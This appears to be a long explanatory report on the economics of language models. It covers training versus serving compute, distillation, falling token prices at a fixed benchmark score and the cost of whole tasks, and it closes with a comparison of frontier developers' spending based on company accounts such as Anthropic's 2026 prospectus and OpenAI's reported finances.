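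The calculation so far assumes that the model answers each request once. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added the number of attempts, k. They looked for the model size, training tokens and attempts that give the highest chance of at least one right answer, with separate limits on training and serving compute:

6 × N × D ≤ training budget

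2 × N × k ≤ serving budget

On a fixed serving budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts at a problem. Researchers fitted a formula for this trade-off to 106 small language models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The best choice was consistently a smaller model trained on far more tokens than Chinchilla's rule recommends. In one test, all models had the same training and serving budgets. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model with about 27 attempts succeeded 49.9% of the time. The best model trained by Chinchilla's rule, which had 455 million parameters and made about two attempts, succeeded 27.3% of the time. The smaller models also did better on the other seven tasks, although on some of them both models solved less than 2% of the problems.

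The advantage shrank somewhat after fine-tuning, because models with very long pretraining are harder to fine-tune. The larger limitation is that the test counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so the result applies only to users who have a way to check each answer. All the models were also far smaller than commercial models.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models with more training compute score higher at any given number of run-time tokens. This is compatible with the result of Roberts and colleagues, since a small model trained for a long time can also use a lot of training compute. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a 2026 review of both kinds of study, concludes that the best balance between training and serving depends on the task and the workload.

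Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applies the trade-off to a company's whole compute budget. For example, a company might use 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving. If ten times the training compute let it cut serving compute tenfold at the same quality, it could use 10 units for each and reduce the total from 101 to 20. With this tenfold-for-tenfold trade-off, the company minimizes total compute by splitting it equally between training and serving. If a tenfold increase in training compute instead cut serving compute a hundredfold, the company should use two thirds of its compute for training.

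OpenAI's estimated spending in 2024 fits this rule only loosely. It spent more than three times as much on inference compute as on final training runs, but well under half as much as on all research and training. The rule also works only while a developer can still trade one kind of compute for the other, for example by training a smaller model for longer. According to Epoch AI's summary of earlier work, the limit of this method is about 16 times the training compute for a fivefold cut in inference compute. These figures are close to those in the 15-billion-parameter row of the first table.

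### Distillation

A developer can also train a large model, the teacher, and use it to train a smaller one, the student. In the original method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In the training text "I really like chocolate", only "chocolate" counts as correct after "I really like", but the teacher's probabilities also show which other words are plausible. In a simpler method, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them.

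The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the simpler method in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It fine-tuned existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Its published scores include these:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (mathematics exam) | MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
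| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The student models kept most of the teacher's ability on the easier mathematics problems but lost much more of it on science and programming. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of released models, small models similarly caught up with larger ones in competition mathematics but not on tests of knowledge.

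Distillation itself takes little compute. If each of DeepSeek's examples had 10,000 tokens, generating them all and training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of Chinchilla's training compute. When DeepSeek instead trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and no teacher, the model scored only 47.0% on AIME.

The main cost of distillation is training the teacher. If a developer trained a 70-billion-parameter teacher only to produce a 35-billion-parameter student, it would have to serve 8.4 trillion tokens to recover the teacher's training compute alone. A developer that also sells the teacher, or uses it to train several students, can spread that cost.

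### Uncertain demand and other assumptions

A developer has to choose a model's size before it knows how many people will use the model. Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that if costs per token are fixed, the expected saving depends only on average demand, but the chance of saving anything depends on the full distribution of demand. Suppose the 35-billion-parameter model has a 90% chance of serving 0.5 trillion tokens and a 10% chance of serving 50 trillion. Average demand is 5.45 trillion, well above the break-even point, so the smaller model saves money on average. Yet the developer has a 90% chance of losing about $270,000 and only a 10% chance of saving about $6.2 million. A large company can take many such bets, but a few losses could put a small one out of business.

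Sardana and colleagues assume that two equally good models receive the same number of requests, but note that a smaller one may attract more because it answers faster. Epoch AI points out that compute bought later is usually cheaper, which weakens the case for spending more on training now to save on serving later.

The calculation also assumes that there is enough new text. A developer with only 3 trillion suitable tokens could not train the 35-billion-parameter model as planned, and repeating text brings diminishing gains. Models with equal pretraining loss may still differ in quality after post-training. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million.

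Mixture-of-experts designs weaken the link between size and serving cost. R1 has 21 times as many parameters as its 32-billion-parameter student, but it needs only 16% more arithmetic per token. The student's main advantage is that it needs far less memory, which matters most to an operator with few users. Zhao and Ren therefore recommend using measured costs instead of FLOP counts:

break-even tokens = extra training cost ÷ saving per served token

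### How developers build model families

Developers train small models for much longer than Chinchilla's rule recommends. Roberts and colleagues list Google's Gemma 7B, trained on 6 trillion tokens, and Gemma 2 9B, trained on 8 trillion. Both received nearly 900 tokens per parameter. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 1,875 per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version and 214 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

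By the corrected formula, Llama 3 8B has the same loss as a balanced model with about 33 billion parameters trained on 0.66 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B took more than five times as much compute to train as the larger model would have, but it uses less compute per served token and makes up the difference after about 12 trillion tokens. The true break-even point is probably higher, because the formula overstates the benefit of such long training. Meta released the model for anyone to run, so much of the saving goes to other companies and users.

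Prices suggest that small models in a family are often used for different tasks than large ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 per million output tokens for the main model, $2 for GPT-5 mini and $0.40 for GPT-5 nano. In the worked example, longer training can shrink a model at most about 6.5-fold at equal quality, so it could not explain a 25-fold price difference by itself. OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes, and prices include profit, but it sells the cheaper versions as less capable. Many buyers evidently accept lower quality for some tasks, which a calculation at fixed loss does not account for.

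## Prices: what a fixed level of performance costs to buy

Most organisations that use large models buy access from a provider and pay by the token. Providers charge separate rates for fresh input, cached input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest public model, lists these rates as $8, $0.20 and $40 per million tokens. Researchers can match old price lists with benchmark scores to work out how the price of a given level of performance has changed.

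### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks. Each time a model set a new record on a benchmark, Epoch AI took its score as a threshold and then looked for the cheapest model at each later date that did at least as well. It combined the input and output prices into one blended price, giving input three times the weight of output. These are the cheapest models that matched GPT-4's 86% on MMLU:

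| Model | Date | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | $2.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | $0.18 |

The price fell about 200-fold in under two years, or roughly 17-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and thresholds, Epoch AI found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest rates come from short periods. For example, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell 62-fold in seven months, from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. A line through the four models gives a rate of nearly 900-fold a year, but prices would have fallen that much only if the same pace had lasted a full year.

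Epoch AI left out reasoning models, because they write so many tokens that a price per token understates their cost. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by pricing the whole benchmark run. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost fell at a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost:

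| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4–11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3–25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 times | 0.7–32 |

The software estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its range includes the possibility of no fall. Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's because they count the extra tokens that newer models write, cover a later period, and have far more models for each benchmark. Epoch AI's estimate from early 2026 is also a five- to tenfold fall a year.

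Other methods give quite different rates. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a LessWrong post based on two programming benchmarks, implies a 64-fold fall a year. On one of the benchmarks, GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task in 2023, and Llama 3.3 70B later matched its score for 0.14 cents. Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, or falls of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Du tracks classes of product, and an economy model sold in 2026 is much better than one sold in 2023, so the price of a fixed level of performance falls faster than Du's rates. For a buyer who wants the same quality of work next year, the best-supported estimate is a five- to tenfold fall in price.

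### Why hard tasks get cheaper faster

Gundlach and colleagues also grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. They suggest that developers of stronger models gained more from distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, but they did not test this.

Prices probably also fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a given score. That first model is often large and expensive, and developers then find cheaper ways to match it. Once small models can do the task, there is less room for further price cuts. Epoch AI's prices for matching GPT-3's score on MMLU fit this pattern. The price fell tenfold in the six months to March 2023, from $20 to $2, but only by about half between April and October 2024, from 13 cents to 7.

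Leaked test questions may also exaggerate the fall, as Epoch AI warns, by raising the scores of cheap models.

### The price of the best model

The price of the strongest models has not fallen steadily. The blended price of OpenAI's main model fell from $37.50 for GPT-4 to $4.81 for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but GPT-6 Astra now costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a blended price of $20. Anthropic's top price also rose in 2026, from $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 to $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5, released in June. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that a full set of benchmarks cost $9,940 to run with Fable 5 and $4,970 with Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. The price then fell by a fifth with Fable 5.2.

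Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, reaching the best score costs ten times as much as before.

On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending per question, and scores there had almost stopped rising among models below a fixed cost. In mathematics, however, a model costing 10 cents a run could match the AIME score that had cost a dollar about three months earlier.

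### The bill for a whole task

The cost of a task depends on three token counts as well as three prices:

cost = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

The tokens that a model writes while reasoning count as output, even if the user never sees them. The table compares a short answer from GPT-4 at its 2023 prices ($30 and $60) with two uses of Fable 5.2 at current prices. The token counts are illustrative, and the last row assumes 100 requests of the median size that SemiAnalysis recorded for coding agents, with 95% of the input read from cache:

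| Task | Fresh input tokens | Cached input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, GPT-4, 2023 | 1,000 | – | 500 | $0.06 |
| Answer after long reasoning, Fable 5.2 | 1,000 | – | 10,000 | $0.41 |
| Coding task by an agent, Fable 5.2 | 440,000 | 8.36 million | 41,300 | $6.84 |

Fable 5.2's tokens cost less than GPT-4's did, but the reasoned answer costs about seven times as much as the short answer, and the agent's task costs more than a hundred times as much. These are different amounts of work, and GPT-4 could not have done the agent's task. Without the cache discount, the agent's task would cost about $72.

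Output can account for most of an agent's cost even when it is a small share of the tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding runs with Kimi K3 at low reasoning effort, using list prices. Output made up under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost, while cached input made up 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost.

Models also differ greatly in how much they write, so the one with the lower price per token can cost more to use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared the bills. These are four of the models, with the input and output prices added together:

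| Model | Listed price | Reasoning tokens | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | 209 million | $643 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | 92 million | $1,169 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | 34 million | $527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | 24 million | $768 |

In 55 of 252 comparisons, each between two models on one set of tasks, the model with the lower listed price cost more, and in the worst case it cost 28 times as much. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but its bill was 22% higher. Excluding reasoning tokens from the bills reduced the number of these reversals by 70%. The cost of a single request is also hard to predict, because the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 when the same model answered the same question again.

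Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting and did not account for how many answers were right. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) divided each model's total cost by the number of right answers on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME exam. GPT-5.6 Terra got 28 right at 2.5 cents per right answer, and Claude Fable 5 got all 30 right at 21.6 cents. Using Fable 5 instead of Terra thus cost about $2.89 more for each of the two additional right answers, over a hundred times Terra's average. Fable 5's most expensive answer cost $1.99, while half of its answers cost 10 cents or less. With so few problems, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in cost is too large to be.

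The cost of a task can also rise after a price cut. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 in September, it cut the price of cached input by 75% and left other prices unchanged. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the average cost of a task at maximum effort rose from $3.14 to $3.76, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without the price cut, the average task would have cost about $5.16. At the next lower effort level, the average cost was $2.72 and the score fell from 66 to 65.

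GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Artificial Analysis found that a task cost only about 60% more because Astra used fewer tokens. On the same version of the firm's index, Astra and Fable 5.1 had equal scores and the same listed prices for fresh input and output, but Astra cost $3.26 a task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Buyers can find such a difference only by running both models on their own tasks.

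### Open-weight and closed models

Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. Only the developer and its partners sell a closed model, and they can charge more. A price tracker's post on Hugging Face's forum, *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, reports that open-weight models cost about 81% less than closed ones on comparable platforms.

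The saving per task is usually smaller than the saving per token. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. At an 81% discount per token, using 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens leaves a saving of 24–71%, while using 10 times as many makes the open-weight model almost twice as expensive. That comparison covers an older generation of models, and cheap open-weight models can still cost far less per task. In a test of business tasks that The Decoder reports, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 3 cents a task and Claude Fable 5 cost $3.48, though Fable 5 scored 12 points higher.

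Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight prices to separate technical progress from shrinking profits. On GPQA Diamond, open-weight prices fell 4.6-fold a year, almost as fast as overall prices. On AIME, they fell 4.7-fold a year while overall prices fell 11.7-fold, so competition among closed models may explain much of the difference. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attribute a price drop of about threefold a year to better methods. In their data, open-weight models offered the best value at low and medium cost, and closed models had the lowest error rates.

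### What price lists leave out

From a price fall alone, we cannot tell whether the provider's costs or its profit margin fell. Some providers temporarily offer models for free to attract customers. Gundlach and colleagues excluded those free offers, along with price increases that occurred when cheap hosts stopped offering old models.

Large customers may negotiate discounts that don't appear in list prices. According to the blog post *LLM deprecations and price changes*, Anthropic ended discounts of 10–15% for enterprise customers in late 2025, which raised their bills although list prices stayed the same. According to the same post, Claude Opus 4.7 may split a text into about 35% more tokens than earlier models did, which has the same effect as a price rise.

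A chip shortage may lead to usage limits or slow replies before it raises list prices. Price can also depend on speed. Anthropic charges twice as much for a version of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast.

Developers also seldom cut the price of an old closed model, so most of the savings go to customers who switch. In September 2026, OpenAI still charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), and $8 for the newer, stronger o3.

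### Forecasts

In March 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that running a trillion-parameter model would cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. It assumes better chips, fuller use of them, more hardware designed for inference, better model designs and some work moving to users' own devices. Costs are considerably higher in Gartner's scenarios for a mix of old and new chips than in those for the newest chips.

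Gartner's forecast of a 90% fall over five years works out to about 1.6-fold a year. This is slower than the five- to tenfold falls described above because Gartner holds the size of the model fixed, while most of the price studies hold its score fixed and let smaller models replace larger ones. The past trend in hardware would be enough to produce most of the forecast fall. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year, which would make it 83% lower after five years. But chip rents rose in 2026, so that trend is not certain to continue.

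Gartner does not expect customers to receive the whole saving, and it expects total spending on inference to rise. It estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as chatbots. If a provider's cost per token fell by 90% and it passed on the whole saving, a task that used 5 times as many tokens would cost the customer half as much as before, and one that used 30 times as many would cost three times as much.

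Forecasts from 2024 were right that the price of a fixed level of performance would fall. *Falling LLM token prices and what they mean for AI companies* predicted that token prices would keep falling rapidly because of better chips, smaller models and better serving methods. The investment firm a16z also expected further falls but thought they might slow because some savings, such as those from quantisation, would be hard to repeat. The later studies do find slower falls than Epoch AI's median of 50-fold a year, partly because their methods differ. A company that planned on falling prices in 2024 did well if it kept giving models the same tasks, but if it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, its blended token price rose from $7.50 to $20.

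## Company accounts: what frontier development costs in full

A company that develops its own models must charge enough to cover training, experiments and staff as well as the cost of serving tokens, unless investors or another line of business make up the difference. For years, outsiders could only estimate these costs. In 2026, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their accounts to list in Hong Kong, Anthropic published a prospectus, and a journalist obtained OpenAI's accounts.

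### The final training run

In the Epoch AI study *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of 45 final training runs. Each model was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. For each run, they worked out which chips the developer used, how many and for how long. They counted the part of the hardware's value that the run used up, then added 23% for networking, plus the cost of electricity.

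By this method, the cost of a frontier run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (plausible range 2.0 to 3.1), which amounts to about 80-fold in five years. Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates gives similar growth, 2.6-fold a year, but costs about twice as high on average. In 2024, the team forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The forecast looks roughly right so far, though that depends on how one prices the chips. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time. As of July 2026, that run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. The record has therefore about doubled each year, which is the bottom of the 2024 range. But the database has cost estimates for only some models, and the chart stops before GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest FLOP estimate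 in Epoch AI's records.

At the illustrative rates used earlier, GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $1.8 billion in 16-bit arithmetic or $1.15 billion in 8-bit. Those are rental prices, and the forecast was for a developer that owns its chips. Halving them, in line with the gap Cottier and colleagues found, gives $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion. The largest run of 2026 has therefore probably cost more than $1 billion at rental prices and close to $1 billion at the cost of ownership.

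The team also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and research staff pay, of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, an imitation of GPT-3. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, staff 29–49% (including shares in the company) and energy only 2–6%.

### What comes before the final run

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Denain and Wu checked whether the same was true of MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending on research compute in the documents for their share sales. They compared each company's reported spending over a year with the cost of training its models, which they estimated using the FLOP-to-dollar formula. They counted the models released over a year starting one quarter later, since a developer pays for a model some months before releasing it.

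| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The percentages are imprecise. Denain and Wu varied utilisation and chip prices over 50,000 random draws, and they also had to guess the FLOP count for some models. The largest single uncertainty is the training cost of MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a range of 6% to 24%, but this estimate is too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs while still counting its experiments in the research total. Z.ai's research figure covers only computing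 services bought from other companies, not hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Research chips sit idle between experiments and spend some of their time on failed jobs and debugging, while engineers keep the chips in a final run as busy as they can. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the 9.6% of spending that went to final runs would have bought about 17.5% of the FLOP, which is still a small part of the total.

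MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and estimates for three companies, with wide error margins, are not enough to establish whether followers need fewer experiments.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800 GPU hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Many commentators quoted this as the cost of building the model and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending.

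The number is believable for the run itself. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the training rule the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in 2.788 million H800 hours, the chips had to average 33% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 22% in 8-bit. Both are within the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for this chip.

But the figure covers only the final run, as DeepSeek said. It leaves out earlier research and trials of designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of serving the model, and it includes only about two months' use of 2,048 chips rather than the full price of the machines. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in the table, DeepSeek would have spent $25 million to $58 million on research compute for V3. This is only a rough guide, because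 nobody outside DeepSeek knows its share.

A fair comparison for the $5.6 million is the cost of another final run, or the roughly $480 million OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024. The gap is still very large, but using OpenAI's whole research budget instead makes it look about ten times larger.

### Anthropic's spending

Anthropic published its prospectus (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026 and amended it twice in November before selling shares to the public. Compute is its largest expense. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), also gives a figure of nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. It finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing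 more slowly, at threefold a year.

The next table combines these figures with those that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, took from the filings:

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
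| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| All operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Between the two quarters, revenue rose by only about $1.25 for each additional dollar spent on compute, compared with average revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter. Anthropic mainly blames compute that it bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. These purchases came to $5 billion, half of the quarter's compute bill. Lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers also reduced revenue by about $600 million. The loss also includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

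Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter is a poor measure of what it costs to develop models, because $21.9 billion of it came from an accounting rule. Investors held notes convertible into shares, and Anthropic had to record a loss as the shares rose in value, although it paid no cash.

The split between research and serving is less clear. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research. The research figure is too high to be compute alone and probably includes researchers' pay and other costs. Tully reports that all compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter and less than revenue, which was about $4.7 billion, in the first. Total compute for the half-year was therefore less than $10.3 billion,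 which leaves less than $7.9 billion for all compute except serving.

On these figures, serving took between 23% and 43% of Anthropic's compute spending, and research took most of the rest. Final training runs must have been a small part of that. At the illustrative rates, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most of the year's Claude models took, costs about 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending.

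### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic has also signed contracts for future compute, and published totals for them range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. The lower ones come from the October prospectus, as Kahn, Tully and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read it. The two highest come from the November amendments and appear in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Most of the differences come from what each total counts:

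| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Future purchases from cloud companies |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All compute commitments in the October prospectus, rounded |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase commitments and leases, including deals signed after 30 September and leases that have not started |
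| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, as of 10 November |

Anthropic is firmly committed to only part of these totals. Tully calculates that 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Of the $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion is in deals that Anthropic can end or that take effect only under certain conditions, which leaves about $682 billion, or 76%. None of the totals includes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without a fixed dollar amount.

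About half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, whereas its compute spending in the third quarter ran at roughly $40 billion a year. Some contracts require payment even if the chips go unused.

Anthropic's customers have committed far less money in return. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and Kahn reports that existing contracts in June guaranteed about $10.8 billion of future revenue. Annualised revenue had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, but that figure is recent sales scaled up to a full year, not a forecast. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale raised more than $100 billion. Together these would pay for a little over half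 of what falls due by 2030, so the rest must come from customers or new investors.

### OpenAI's spending

OpenAI has not published a prospectus. The most detailed figures come from accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, which TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) summarises:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
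| Cost of revenue (mostly serving) | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

Other evidence supports these accounts. The Financial Times separately reported total spending of $34 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). That equals the revenue plus the operating loss in the table. Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for research compute in 2024 would be 64% of that year's research and development costs, which is plausible because those costs also include salaries. In 2025, $10.59 billion of the research and development spending went to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main suppliers of compute.

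Spending has since accelerated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion. Citing the Financial Times, Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, which implies expenses of about $23.5 billion. Anthropic's expenses were $6 billion lower and its revenue $7 billion higher. OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to about $105 billion as planned.

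OpenAI has also raised its long-term spending target for compute, from the $600 billion it gave investors in February to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. These totals are not directly comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion, because OpenAI can revise its plans, while Anthropic's figure is a sum of signed contracts, some of which run to 2045.

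### A one-gigawatt data centre

Both companies rent most of their hardware, so someone else usually pays to build it. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, then $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it. Gemini Ultra's training run needed an estimated 35 megawatts, so one such site could power almost 30 runs of that size at once.

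If the owner spread the whole $38 billion evenly over five years, the site would cost about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. The real annual cost should be lower, because buildings and power equipment last longer than chips. Even at $8.5 billion per site, Anthropic's compute spending of close to $40 billion a year would pay for four or five such sites, not counting their owners' profit.

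Renting has kept Anthropic's capital spending low, at $482 million in the first half of 2026. That is changing because the company plans to buy or lease chips itself and install them in dedicated sites that others operate. It expects this to cost less than buying compute at short notice, but it has to commit the money years ahead.

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build the sites, would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings or borrow. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI still thought a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to slow the growth of frontier compute.

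### How users pay for research

Whatever a developer earns above its serving costs can go towards research:

revenue needed to cover research = research cost ÷ share of revenue left after serving

OpenAI relied on investors to cover part of its costs in 2025. It spent 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving its models, which left 43 cents for everything else. At that rate, it would have needed about $45 billion of revenue, more than three times what it had, to cover its $19.18 billion of research and development, before paying for marketing or administration.

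Kahn reports that Anthropic's serving cost rose 135% in a year to $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. That implies a cost of about $1.0 billion a year earlier, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Serving cost therefore fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents. This left $13.9 billion in the half-year for research, staff and everything else, and the business made a small profit before share-based pay and other non-cash charges.

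The two companies' figures are not fully comparable, because companies can record the compute for free users under different headings. Their customers also differ. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in that period came from businesses that pay for what they use. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users in mid-2026, of whom about 50 million subscribed. Free users use compute on every request but pay no subscription fee, so a developer's finances depend less on how many users it has than on how much they pay.

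A developer could make more money for a while by stopping research. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 exceeded the cost of serving its models by $5.6 billion. But prices fall so fast that, without improvement, a model soon has to compete with much cheaper ones. Research is therefore a recurring cost, and OpenAI's research costs rose about 2.5-fold in 2025.

A developer with few users has to recover its research costs from far fewer tokens. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop, including experiments and staff. Spread over 1,000 trillion served tokens, that adds $1 to the cost of a million tokens. Spread over 10 trillion, it adds $100, more than twice what Anthropic charges for a million output tokens from Fable 5.2. Google would process 1,000 trillion tokens in about nine days at its May rate, while OpenAI would need 27 years at its early 2024 rate.

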